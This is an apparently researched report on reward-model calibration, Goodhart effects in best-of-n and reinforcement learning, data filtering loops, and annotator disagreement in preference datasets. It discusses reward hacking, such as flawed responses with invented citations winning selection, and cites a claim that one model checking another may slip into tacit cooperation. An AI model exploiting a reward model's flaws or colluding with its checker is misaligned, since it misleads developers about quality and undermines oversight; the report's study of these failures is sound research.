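Expected calibration error averages over ordinary test pairs. Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and filtering rules that keep the pairs with the widest margins all select for unusually high scores, which make up a tiny part of that average.

High scores are partly luck, and this alone is harmless. Let a response's score be its true value plus an error, both independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average true value of responses with score s is then

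s × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error) = s / 2.

The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, and the scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an expected score of about 3.55. Its expected true value is half of that, about 1.77, and the other half is favorable error.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. People who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which in this example means halving every score. A predictor that already halves the scores forecasts 1.77 for the winner and is right on average, so selection alone does not break calibration.

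*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same proportional split between value and noise, and adds that if this were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the effect as the easiest form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A harder form, which it calls extremal, occurs when optimization reaches outputs on which the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. The sceptics' argument requires a problem of this kind, in which errors among the highest-scoring outputs differ from errors elsewhere.

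### A rare flaw

Now suppose that 1% of responses have a flaw that adds 6 points to the score but nothing to the true value, such as an invented citation that makes an answer look well sourced. The probability that a batch of 100 contains at least one flawed response is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a flawed response gets the highest score in about 60% of all batches.

| Responses in batch | Flawed response wins | Winner's average true value without the flaw | Winner's average true value with the flaw |
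|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 22% | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 61% | 1.77 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 2.29 | 1.06 |

With the flaw, sampling more than about 25 responses no longer helps, and the highest-scoring of 100 responses is worse than the highest-scoring of 10. Halving the score now gives a predicted true value of about 2.7 for the highest-scoring of 100, more than three times the actual average.

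The flaw barely changes the results on ordinary test pairs. Without it, the better of two random responses has the higher score 75% of the time. About 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed response, which almost always gets the higher score but is better only half the time, so accuracy falls to 74.5%. If the developer had calibrated the margins perfectly on responses without the flaw, the flaw would raise the ECE from 0 to about 0.01. *RewardUQ* treats an ECE of up to 0.05 as reasonable when choosing its settings.

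Sorting predictions into bins hides the problem further. Among predictions with confidence above 0.9, average confidence is 95% and accuracy is 91%, which looks like mild overconfidence. But among pairs with margins above 6, about 13 in every 1,000, the model's confidence is at least 99.8% and its accuracy is only about 80%.

A confidence filter would also let the flaw through. A developer who builds preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 100 responses would label a flawed response as preferred for about 60% of prompts. Those pairs would tend to have the widest margins, so the filter would be especially likely to keep them.

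This example illustrates the problem but doesn't estimate how often real reward models fail. Its 6-point bonus is more than four standard deviations of the ordinary scores, and testing would reveal a more common flaw. Real scores also may not be normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined reference scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that they departed systematically from a normal distribution, particularly in the tails.

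### Errors at the top of the range

The example belongs to a wider theory of how errors among the highest scores decide what selection achieves. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, larger batches help at first and hurt later. The best wrong score catches up at a batch size of roughly

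n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If correct answers have a mean score of 1, wrong answers have a mean of 0, and σ_c = 1, then n* is about 260 when σ_w is 1.3 but about 7 when σ_w is 1.5. Yet the reward model ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 73% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. A test on ordinary pairs would therefore barely distinguish the two models, even though a developer can safely optimize against the first much further than the second.

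Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on how the reward model scores the best responses. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show that errors among the best responses matter most. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of responses gets 63% of the probability and the bottom half gets 0.7%. Measures that average over all responses can therefore make a reward model look worse than it is, as well as better. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top tenth correctly quickly approached the best possible result as optimization increased.

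The flaw in the example adds at most 6 points, which is why the winner's true value recovers a little in batches of 1,000. Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit. Their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the errors grow, so a very high score is much more likely to come from an enormous error than from high quality. Suppose true value is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Responses scoring above 10 then have an average true value of about 0.3, and those scoring above 100 about 0.03. If the errors were standard normal instead, responses scoring above 10 would have an average true value of just over 5.

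Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold eventually returns the average true value to what it was without selection. The usual reinforcement learning penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent this. Heavy tails make extreme scores common enough that shifting a tiny amount of probability toward them greatly raises the average score. A model can therefore reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original and producing nothing better.

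*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors. If ρ is the overall correlation between the score and the goal, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 supports keeping about the top half, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Safely keeping the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors the danger is far smaller, because the correlation among top scores falls extremely slowly as selection tightens.

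Reward models have shown little sign so far of such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found roughly normal scores in most of their tests, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also proved that stricter selection raises true value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The flaw in the earlier example meets both conditions and still does damage at 100 and 1,000 responses, so a guarantee about the limit of ever stricter selection offers little protection at practical batch sizes.

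Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that error is independent of true value is also doubtful. Suppose only middling responses, with true values between −1 and 1, have errors. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these responses, and selecting for high scores cannot raise the average true value above 1. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, find that dependence does no serious harm when true value and error are both normally distributed and true value varies more than error. But they also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur on the worst outcomes, and selection drives true value toward its minimum.

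### When a filter chooses its successor's data

A reward model's mistakes become harder to correct when it selects the data for the next reward model. Suppose a reward model scores long, wrong answers above short, correct ones, and a pool contains 1,000 such pairs. Annotators labeled 700 of them correctly. A successor trained on the whole pool would learn to favor the short answer with a probability of about 0.7. If the developer first discards every label that contradicts the old model, only the 300 wrong labels remain, and the successor's confidence in the long answer rises toward 1. If the developer instead flips the contradicting labels, the successor trains on 1,000 wrong labels.

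If the developer takes test pairs from the same filtered data, the successor agrees with nearly all of them at high confidence, and its calibration appears excellent. But both the training set and the test set are missing the correctly labeled pairs that the filter removed by mistake.

Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, also shows how one tool's errors can pass through several stages unnoticed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. A developer who filters with the tool removes such sentences, and an evaluator who then uses the same tool counts their absence as an improvement. Perspective API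 is not a reward model, and the filtering and evaluation often took place in separate projects.

Small biases can also compound when a language model repeatedly trains on its own highest-scoring outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model generates several candidates, one is chosen according to a Bradley-Terry model, and the next model trains on the chosen outputs. With many candidates, each round multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. Suppose two equally good styles start at 50% each and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, which corresponds to a confidence of only 0.525 that it is better. The favored style reaches 73% after 10 rounds and 99% after 50.

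Ferbach and colleagues prove that in the long run only the highest-reward outputs remain. Mixing original data into every training round keeps the drift bounded, though *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) says this helps but does not fully restore diversity.

### What it takes to break the loop

Defenders of filtering reply that developers don't have to run a closed loop. Fresh human labels can correct the reward model between rounds, as Skywork's human-verified gold set did, and programs can check code or arithmetic without a reward model.

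Repeating the filtering can also improve it. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026), a model selects the examples it rates most likely to be clean, trains on them and selects again. Its estimate of which examples are accurate improves as the model does, and a new model trained from scratch on the last round's selection outperformed the original. This is good evidence that early mistakes need not become permanent. It is weaker evidence that repeated filtering would correct a systematic preference like the one for long answers, because the filter removes the labels that contradict it.

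Whether fresh labels help depends on which responses people read. In the example of the rare flaw, someone who reads 20 random responses has an 82% chance of seeing no flawed one. If they instead read the highest-scoring response from each of 20 batches of 100, about 12 would be flawed. Developers therefore need labels on the responses their reward model scores highest. They also need labels on a sample of the pairs it discards, which could show that most of the removed labels were right. They must keep the new labels even when the model disagrees, because passing them through the same filter would remove the corrections.

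The checks must also fail in different ways from the reward model. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of several judges' scores can reveal an error the judges all share. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores are identical to those for a response that really is two points better. Telling the cases apart requires outside evidence. That evidence contains errors too, so they recommend two sources that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026), however, argues that when one model checks another, the two tend to slip into tacit cooperation.

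All this costs money and has to continue, because each new language model can produce flaws that were rare in its predecessor's output. Zhang and colleagues call periodic human feedback the standard remedy for overoptimization, but say it is costly and slow. Correction is also easier for some data than for others. A program can run code to check whether it works. For a question of tone or politics, the outside evidence is more people's judgment, and if they disagree, the developer has to decide whose labels to use as the correction.

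## Two views of disputed preferences

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. Pluralists think the split shows how people differ in their values, tastes and readings of the prompt, so a developer who deletes it is deciding whose view counts. The opposing view, here called the measurement view, comes from psychology and survey research. On this view, people often answer without having a preference, or make one up on the spot, so some of the split may not reflect anything a model should learn.

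### Disagreement as information

Researchers who build language datasets have long treated disagreement between annotators as error and removed it by majority vote. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that this confuses error with "human label variation", Plank's 2022 term for disagreement that comes from ambiguous tasks and differing perspectives. Errors include misclicks and misread instructions, and clearer guidelines can reduce them. Variation occurs when, for example, two annotators weigh accuracy against empathy differently without either being wrong. Xu and colleagues cite a study of two preference datasets that attributed fewer than a quarter of disagreements purely to error. They want developers to preserve variation as an end in itself (the *Selbstzweck* of the title), even where doing so doesn't make a model more accurate.

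A model can still settle on one answer when annotators disagree. Xu and colleagues compare the problem to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but also publishes the dissenting opinions. Similarly, a developer could train a model to give one answer and still release every annotator's vote.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and criticizes what it calls the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which statistical methods treat annotators as instruments for reading one true label and so mistake pluralism for error. If 20% of annotators share a view that the other 80% reject, nearly every majority label on that subject will go against them. A method that rates annotators by agreement with the majority will mark them as unreliable, and may then discount their votes on everything else. In one study in the review, annotators were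 more likely to flag hate speech when it targeted their own racial group. The review also finds that annotators in insecure jobs tend to give the answers they think the client wants, so high agreement may partly reflect working conditions.

Some disagreement remains after annotators check their work, which supports the pluralist view. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 items in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and explained their labels. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they reviewed their own labels and explanations, and to 0.69 after they reviewed each other's. Checking removed much of the original disagreement, but the items still had an average of 1.28 accepted labels each. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports a case study in which disagreement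 came mainly from annotators' stable individual tendencies and consistent patterns of agreement with one another, rather than random noise.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) provides further evidence on differences between people. It draws on 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Some participants happened to ask nearly the same question, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists. The researchers found that people's preferences still differed when the topic was the same.

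Kirk and colleagues also simulated different panels choosing one model for everyone. In the US sample, panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better models for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. An average score would not have shown that loss. Even the most widely preferred model had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice among the four they saw.

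### What one score learns from a mixed population

Pluralists can also point to a mathematical result from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell's *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They define "hidden context" as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to another option.

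The result follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. If training compares every pair of responses equally often and the model can give each response any score, the loss is lowest when, for every response a,

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The right side is proportional to the Borda count. The left side is the same increasing function of r_a for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must get a higher score.

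Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of people who prefer each response to each of the others. The Borda count includes one half for each response against itself. The scores minimize the loss, with A's score set to zero.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Learned score |
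|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 0.30 | −1.24 |

Most people prefer response A to response B, but the reward model scores B higher, with a confidence of 0.58, because everyone prefers B to a third response, C. More labels would not correct this. A developer who discarded the labels that contradict the model would discard the majority's votes on A and B. This distortion can occur only with three or more responses, because with two, the difference between their scores can match any vote share.

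Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to 80% of users by 1 point each and increases it by 10 points each for the other 20%. Mentioning it then produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But the reward model learns a margin of 1.39 against mentioning it, and its confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated to the votes. The votes would be the same if the 20% gained 1,000 points each instead of 10.

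Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking of options by average benefit. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that intense preferences should always take priority.

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the response. They tested the method on Anthropic's data for a helpful and harmless assistant. Annotators had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the models were not given the instruction that applied. The method still detected the conflict between the two instructions. In one version, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores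 for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

The conflict also affected how reward models judged responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous help. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to the safe one on 25% of these prompts. Ranking responses by the low end of their predicted score range reduced this to 13% in the best version of the method. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

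But Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy and irrational choices as hidden context, along with differences in values. They prove that if such noise affects every response in the same way, the reward model does rank responses by average benefit. Their theorems describe what training does with disagreement but don't establish how much of it comes from differences in values.

### Answers that may not be preferences

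Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have skipped the question of whether annotators' answers are preferences. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, they say developers should settle this question before working out how to combine the answers.

They draw on sixty years of research in the behavioral sciences. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same survey questions months apart, their answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Psychologists later showed that people often construct preferences while answering. For example, a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate are the same fact, but people choose differently depending on which they are shown.

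Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types that they place on a range from no signal to strong signal. The examples are pairs or sets of ratings that one person gave the same response in PRISM.

| Type | What it is | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | An ordinary reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
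| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rating reflects confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
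| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 | Train on it and represent disagreement |

The last row does not rule out pluralism. Ghafouri and colleagues accept methods that represent disagreement when the preferences are genuine, but they object to assuming that every vote expresses a genuine preference.

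The two views conflict more directly when annotators interpret a question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A pluralist can treat their disagreement as information about what people want from an answer. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that the annotators have answered different questions, and that the developer should rewrite the question before drawing any conclusion about values.

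### The PRISM and PluriHarms tests

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked in PRISM for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, and 136 of the 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In 44 of the inconsistent pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical. They read these 44 and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

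Their second dataset was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Each person saw each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, they judged that both prompts made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of these comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of comparisons, people rated the prompt the researchers considered less harmful more than 15 points higher.

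In the third test, Ghafouri and colleagues examined whether inconsistency affects the majority label. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator by dividing the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected from a random set of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points. The researchers report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

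### How much the tests establish

The 44 PRISM cases show that people sometimes give an identical item very different ratings, but they don't show how often this happens. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of a set of known inconsistencies, not 57% of annotations. The researchers acknowledge this, and that others might classify some cases differently.

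The topics of the 44 cases matter more for the dispute over values. The researchers classed all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. The only other non-attitudes were seven answers to factual questions. None came from the 18 other cases that involved opinions, values or specific tasks, and only four of the 44 cases were about values. The test therefore gives good reason to distrust detailed ratings of greetings, which few pluralists would defend, but little evidence that people lack preferences on contested questions. Constructed preferences are a more serious problem for pluralists, because the researchers put three of the four cases about values in that category.

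Some of the 44 pairs may not be true repeats. After the opening prompt, PRISM participants rated two responses sampled from the same model. In a short exchange these could easily be identical, so a person may have rated two copies side by side. In other cases the same exchange may have come up in two conversations, and the earlier turns could have affected the rating. A slider is also less precise than a choice between two responses, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that it adds some noise within each person's ratings.

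A robustness check gives a much higher rate for PRISM, with 54.9% of 43,933 pairs inconsistent at the same similarity threshold. But the check appears to match items by prompt alone, and PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening prompt. Giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent. Matching by prompt alone would also explain why the rate stays between 54% and 55% whatever the similarity threshold.

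The inconsistency ratio has a different weakness. It doesn't involve asking anyone the same question twice, so it can count real differences between prompts as inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. If five prompts on one theme get steadily worse, someone who rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 will have a high variance within the theme, while someone who rates them all 100 will have none. The ratio would count the first person as less consistent, even though they may have read more carefully. Still, most annotators' ratings varied less within themes than random grouping would predict, which suggests some stable structure in their judgments.

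The reported 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To measure changes in the majority label, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five people. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the majority changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. Adding the two counts gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the reported 18.6% but would not be the effect of removing inconsistent annotators alone.

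Some of these changes could be due to chance. On a prompt where 60% of people say "harmful", a majority of a random panel of five will say so only 68% of the time. The researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen halves. Close votes are common in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues aimed for 84% of the prompts to fall in the middle of the harm scale, so the same filter would probably change fewer labels in an ordinary dataset.

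Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether their filters would improve one. Their tests give good reason to check annotators' consistency but don't yet show that removing inconsistent annotators helps.

### A consistency filter can select a viewpoint

Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between annotators' inconsistency ratios and their average harm ratings. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data toward permissive judgments, so it won't cancel out as random noise would. A pluralist can argue from the same correlation that filtering out people with high ratios mostly removes the more permissive annotators, so the developer ends up with a stricter standard of harm without choosing it.

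The pluralist reading is at least as plausible, given how the ratio works. Someone who thinks almost any request about weapons is dangerous will rate them all similarly. Someone who thinks the danger depends on the details will give more varied ratings, probably with a lower average. The filter would then favor a particular way of judging harm, whether or not the people it removed had stable opinions.

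The filter is less likely to remove a recognizable social group. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. But these and other personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted inconsistency. The filter could therefore remove many of a panel's more permissive members without changing its mix of ages, incomes and political views, and a demographic check would miss the loss.

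Some inconsistent answers that look like non-attitudes may come from people who care a great deal. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person with several priorities that can conflict, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting family. Someone forced to choose between a thousand strangers and their own mother may answer arbitrarily and change their answer the next time. Someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag may do the same out of indifference. Because a forced choice doesn't distinguish these cases, Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, these reports considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's priorities.

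### Asking the same person again

The two views differ on how often people would repeat their answer if asked the same question twice. Suppose 100 annotators split 60/40 between A and B. If the split reflects settled preferences, everyone gives the same answer the second time. If instead each person picks A with probability 0.6 every time, the expected share who repeat their answer is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. In both cases, the expected vote is 60/40 each time.

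Real groups are probably mixed. Suppose 60 of the 100 people have settled preferences and 40 answer at random. On average, 20 of those 40 choose A and 20 choose B, so a 60/40 vote means the other 60 people split 40 to 20. About 80 people would repeat their answer if asked again. A developer who could identify and remove the people answering at random would find that the rest favor A by two to one. Some disagreement would remain, as pluralists expect, but the original vote share would have overstated it.

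In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% made edits, usually small ones. This is some evidence that people's preferences are stable, which supports the pluralists. It would be stronger evidence if participants had given similar answers without seeing their earlier ones, because people tend to endorse their own words when they see them again.

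The same study also gives the measurement view some support. Participants talked with four models, then both ranked them and rated them on a slider. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in only 69% of trials. Chance would give 25%, so people clearly had preferences between the models, but in nearly a third of trials their first choice depended on how the researchers asked. Broad views about how AI should behave may therefore be much more stable than judgments of particular conversations, which are mostly what reward models learn from.

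Consistent answers to a repeated question don't show that an annotator understood it as the developer intended. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently even if the developer meant something else. Filtering by repeated answers could still favor strict annotators over those who weigh each case, because a simple rule is easier to repeat than a careful judgment.

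Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% adds only $250 to a $5,000 dataset. Yet people rarely rate the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets, so the researchers had to use PRISM and PluriHarms. When each annotator has voted only once, a developer looking at a 60/40 split cannot tell whether the annotators firmly disagree or are guessing.

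## Does confidence track correctness on familiar and unfamiliar data?

A developer needs only labeled pairs that a reward model hasn't seen to test its confidence, and doesn't have to settle what disagreement among annotators means first. On pairs similar to the training data, reward models are usually right more often when they are more confident, although their confidence is often too high until a developer rescales it. On unfamiliar pairs, the results are worse and more varied, and the most common failure is overconfidence.

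Confidence can be useful for ranking judgments by how likely they are to be correct, even when its values are inaccurate. Several of the studies below measure only the ranking or only the accuracy of the values. Filters with a fixed threshold need accurate values, and so does some reinforcement learning. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for software-writing agents, argues that calibration errors bias training when the score is used directly as the reward. For example, if attempts that score 0.7 succeed only half the time, their reward is 0.2 too high.

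### Measuring ranking and calibration

Because ECE tests only the stated value, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges in several domains, relies mainly on two other measures. One is log loss, the same loss that developers minimize in training. The other is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right judgment and 0 for a wrong one. If all the pairs in a bin have the same confidence, the Brier score equals

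Σ (n_b / N) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) × accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b).

The first sum measures how wrong the stated confidences are. For a given overall accuracy, the second sum shrinks as accuracy differs more between bins, so useful ranking lowers it. The invented three-bin model from the start of the report has an ECE of 0.069 and a Brier score of 0.214. A model that gives every pair a confidence of 0.661 has an ECE of 0 but a worse Brier score of 0.224.

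ECE also depends on how the evaluator chooses the bins, and it overstates calibration error on small test sets. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores 200 pairs spread evenly over ten bins. With only 20 pairs in each bin, chance alone shifts the accuracy by several points, and the expected ECE is about 0.07. A gap of a few points between two small test sets is therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

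### More confident judgments are more often right

*WildReward* trained reward models on 186,000 real exchanges in which the user's next message showed how satisfied they were. The score is the expected level of satisfaction, from 1 to 4. The paper tested how well these scores rank answers on the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better one is known. These pairs don't come from the training conversations, so they are only loosely familiar, as ordinary requests covering chat, mathematics, code and safety.

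When the team kept only pairs with a margin above 0.2, about half of the pairs remained, and accuracy on them was 87%. The larger of the two WildReward models was right on 78.4% of all the pairs. If the threshold test used that model, it removed about 70% of the model's errors and 45% of its correct judgments. That is much better than discarding half the pairs at random, but about 70% of the discarded judgments were still right.

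Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, found a similar rise in accuracy with a different kind of reward model. They ask a language model to name the better of two responses with a single letter, A or B, and use the difference between the two letters' log probabilities as a confidence score. With Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose steadily with this score on the three datasets they used to train their own judge, which cover general requests, code and mathematics.

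Zhu and colleagues then used the confidence score on benchmarks outside those datasets, having the judge write a short reconsideration before its final verdict whenever the score was below 5. Reconsidering every pair raised accuracy on all of RM-Bench from 74.8% to 84.2%. Reconsidering only the low-confidence pairs raised it to 81.9%, about three-quarters of the gain. If the pairs had been chosen at random, accuracy would have risen in a straight line with the amount of text the judge wrote. The actual curve was concave, with higher accuracy for the same amount of text, so the score helped locate the errors.

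Their results don't show that the stated probability is accurate. They call a score of 5 a moderate threshold, which would be odd if the corresponding probability of 99.3% were trustworthy. Training also lowered the scores, even as single-letter accuracy on RewardBench, another general benchmark, rose from 81.9% to 90.5%. A threshold chosen for one version of a judge may therefore work poorly for the next.

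The third test compares judges with human votes instead of an answer key. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight language models judge pairs of answers from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. Each judge rated both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as helpfulness and factuality. They repeated the test with the answers in the opposite order, then averaged the differences into one score gap. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with the human vote 53% of the time when the gap was small and 85% of the time when it was above 4 points.

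### Stated values often need rescaling

WildReward's raw score margins give confidences that are far too low. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a margin of 0.2 into a confidence of 0.55, although the model was right on 87% of the pairs with larger margins. Because scores run only from 1 to 4, the formula can never give a confidence above 0.95. After Platt scaling was fitted on half of the RM-Bench pairs, WildReward had an ECE of 2.8% on the other half, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. This is good evidence that the margins contain enough information for accurate probabilities, but the scaling was fitted with labels from the same benchmark.

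In Kargi and Salinas's study, by contrast, the score gaps made all eight judges overconfident. For the best-calibrated judge, putting the gap directly into the sigmoid function gave an ECE of 0.14. Temperature scaling, which first multiplies every gap by one fitted number, lowered it to 0.03. The fitted number ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 across the judges, and multiplying by a number below 1 reduces confidence. At 0.5, a gap of 4 points corresponds to a confidence of 0.88 instead of 0.98.

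These values apply only when both the person and the judge pick a winner. When ties counted as a third verdict, judges and people agreed on only 44% to 48% of comparisons. A developer who reads 0.88 as the chance that a person would actively prefer the answer therefore still overestimates that chance.

Rescaling helped most when Kargi and Salinas combined many judgments to estimate Elo ratings for 55 language models. Estimates based on simple wins, losses and ties differed from the human ratings by 45.9 points on average, compared with 17.9 points for those based on rescaled probabilities. Rescaling hardly changed the order of the models, which was already roughly right, but it shrank the gaps between them, which the judges had exaggerated.

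*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports lower expected calibration error (ECE), measured on the quality of single responses rather than on pairs. Its reward model gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, which the researchers grouped into bad, normal and good. They checked these probabilities on RewardBench against quality labels that GPT-4o and people had verified.

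| Model | ECE for quality tiers | Accuracy for quality tiers | Accuracy on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without reward training | 26.7% | 69.6% | |
| Ordinal reward model | 10.6% | 81.0% | 91.3% |
| Ordinal reward model also trained on quality tiers | 5.2% | 90.9% | 88.9% |

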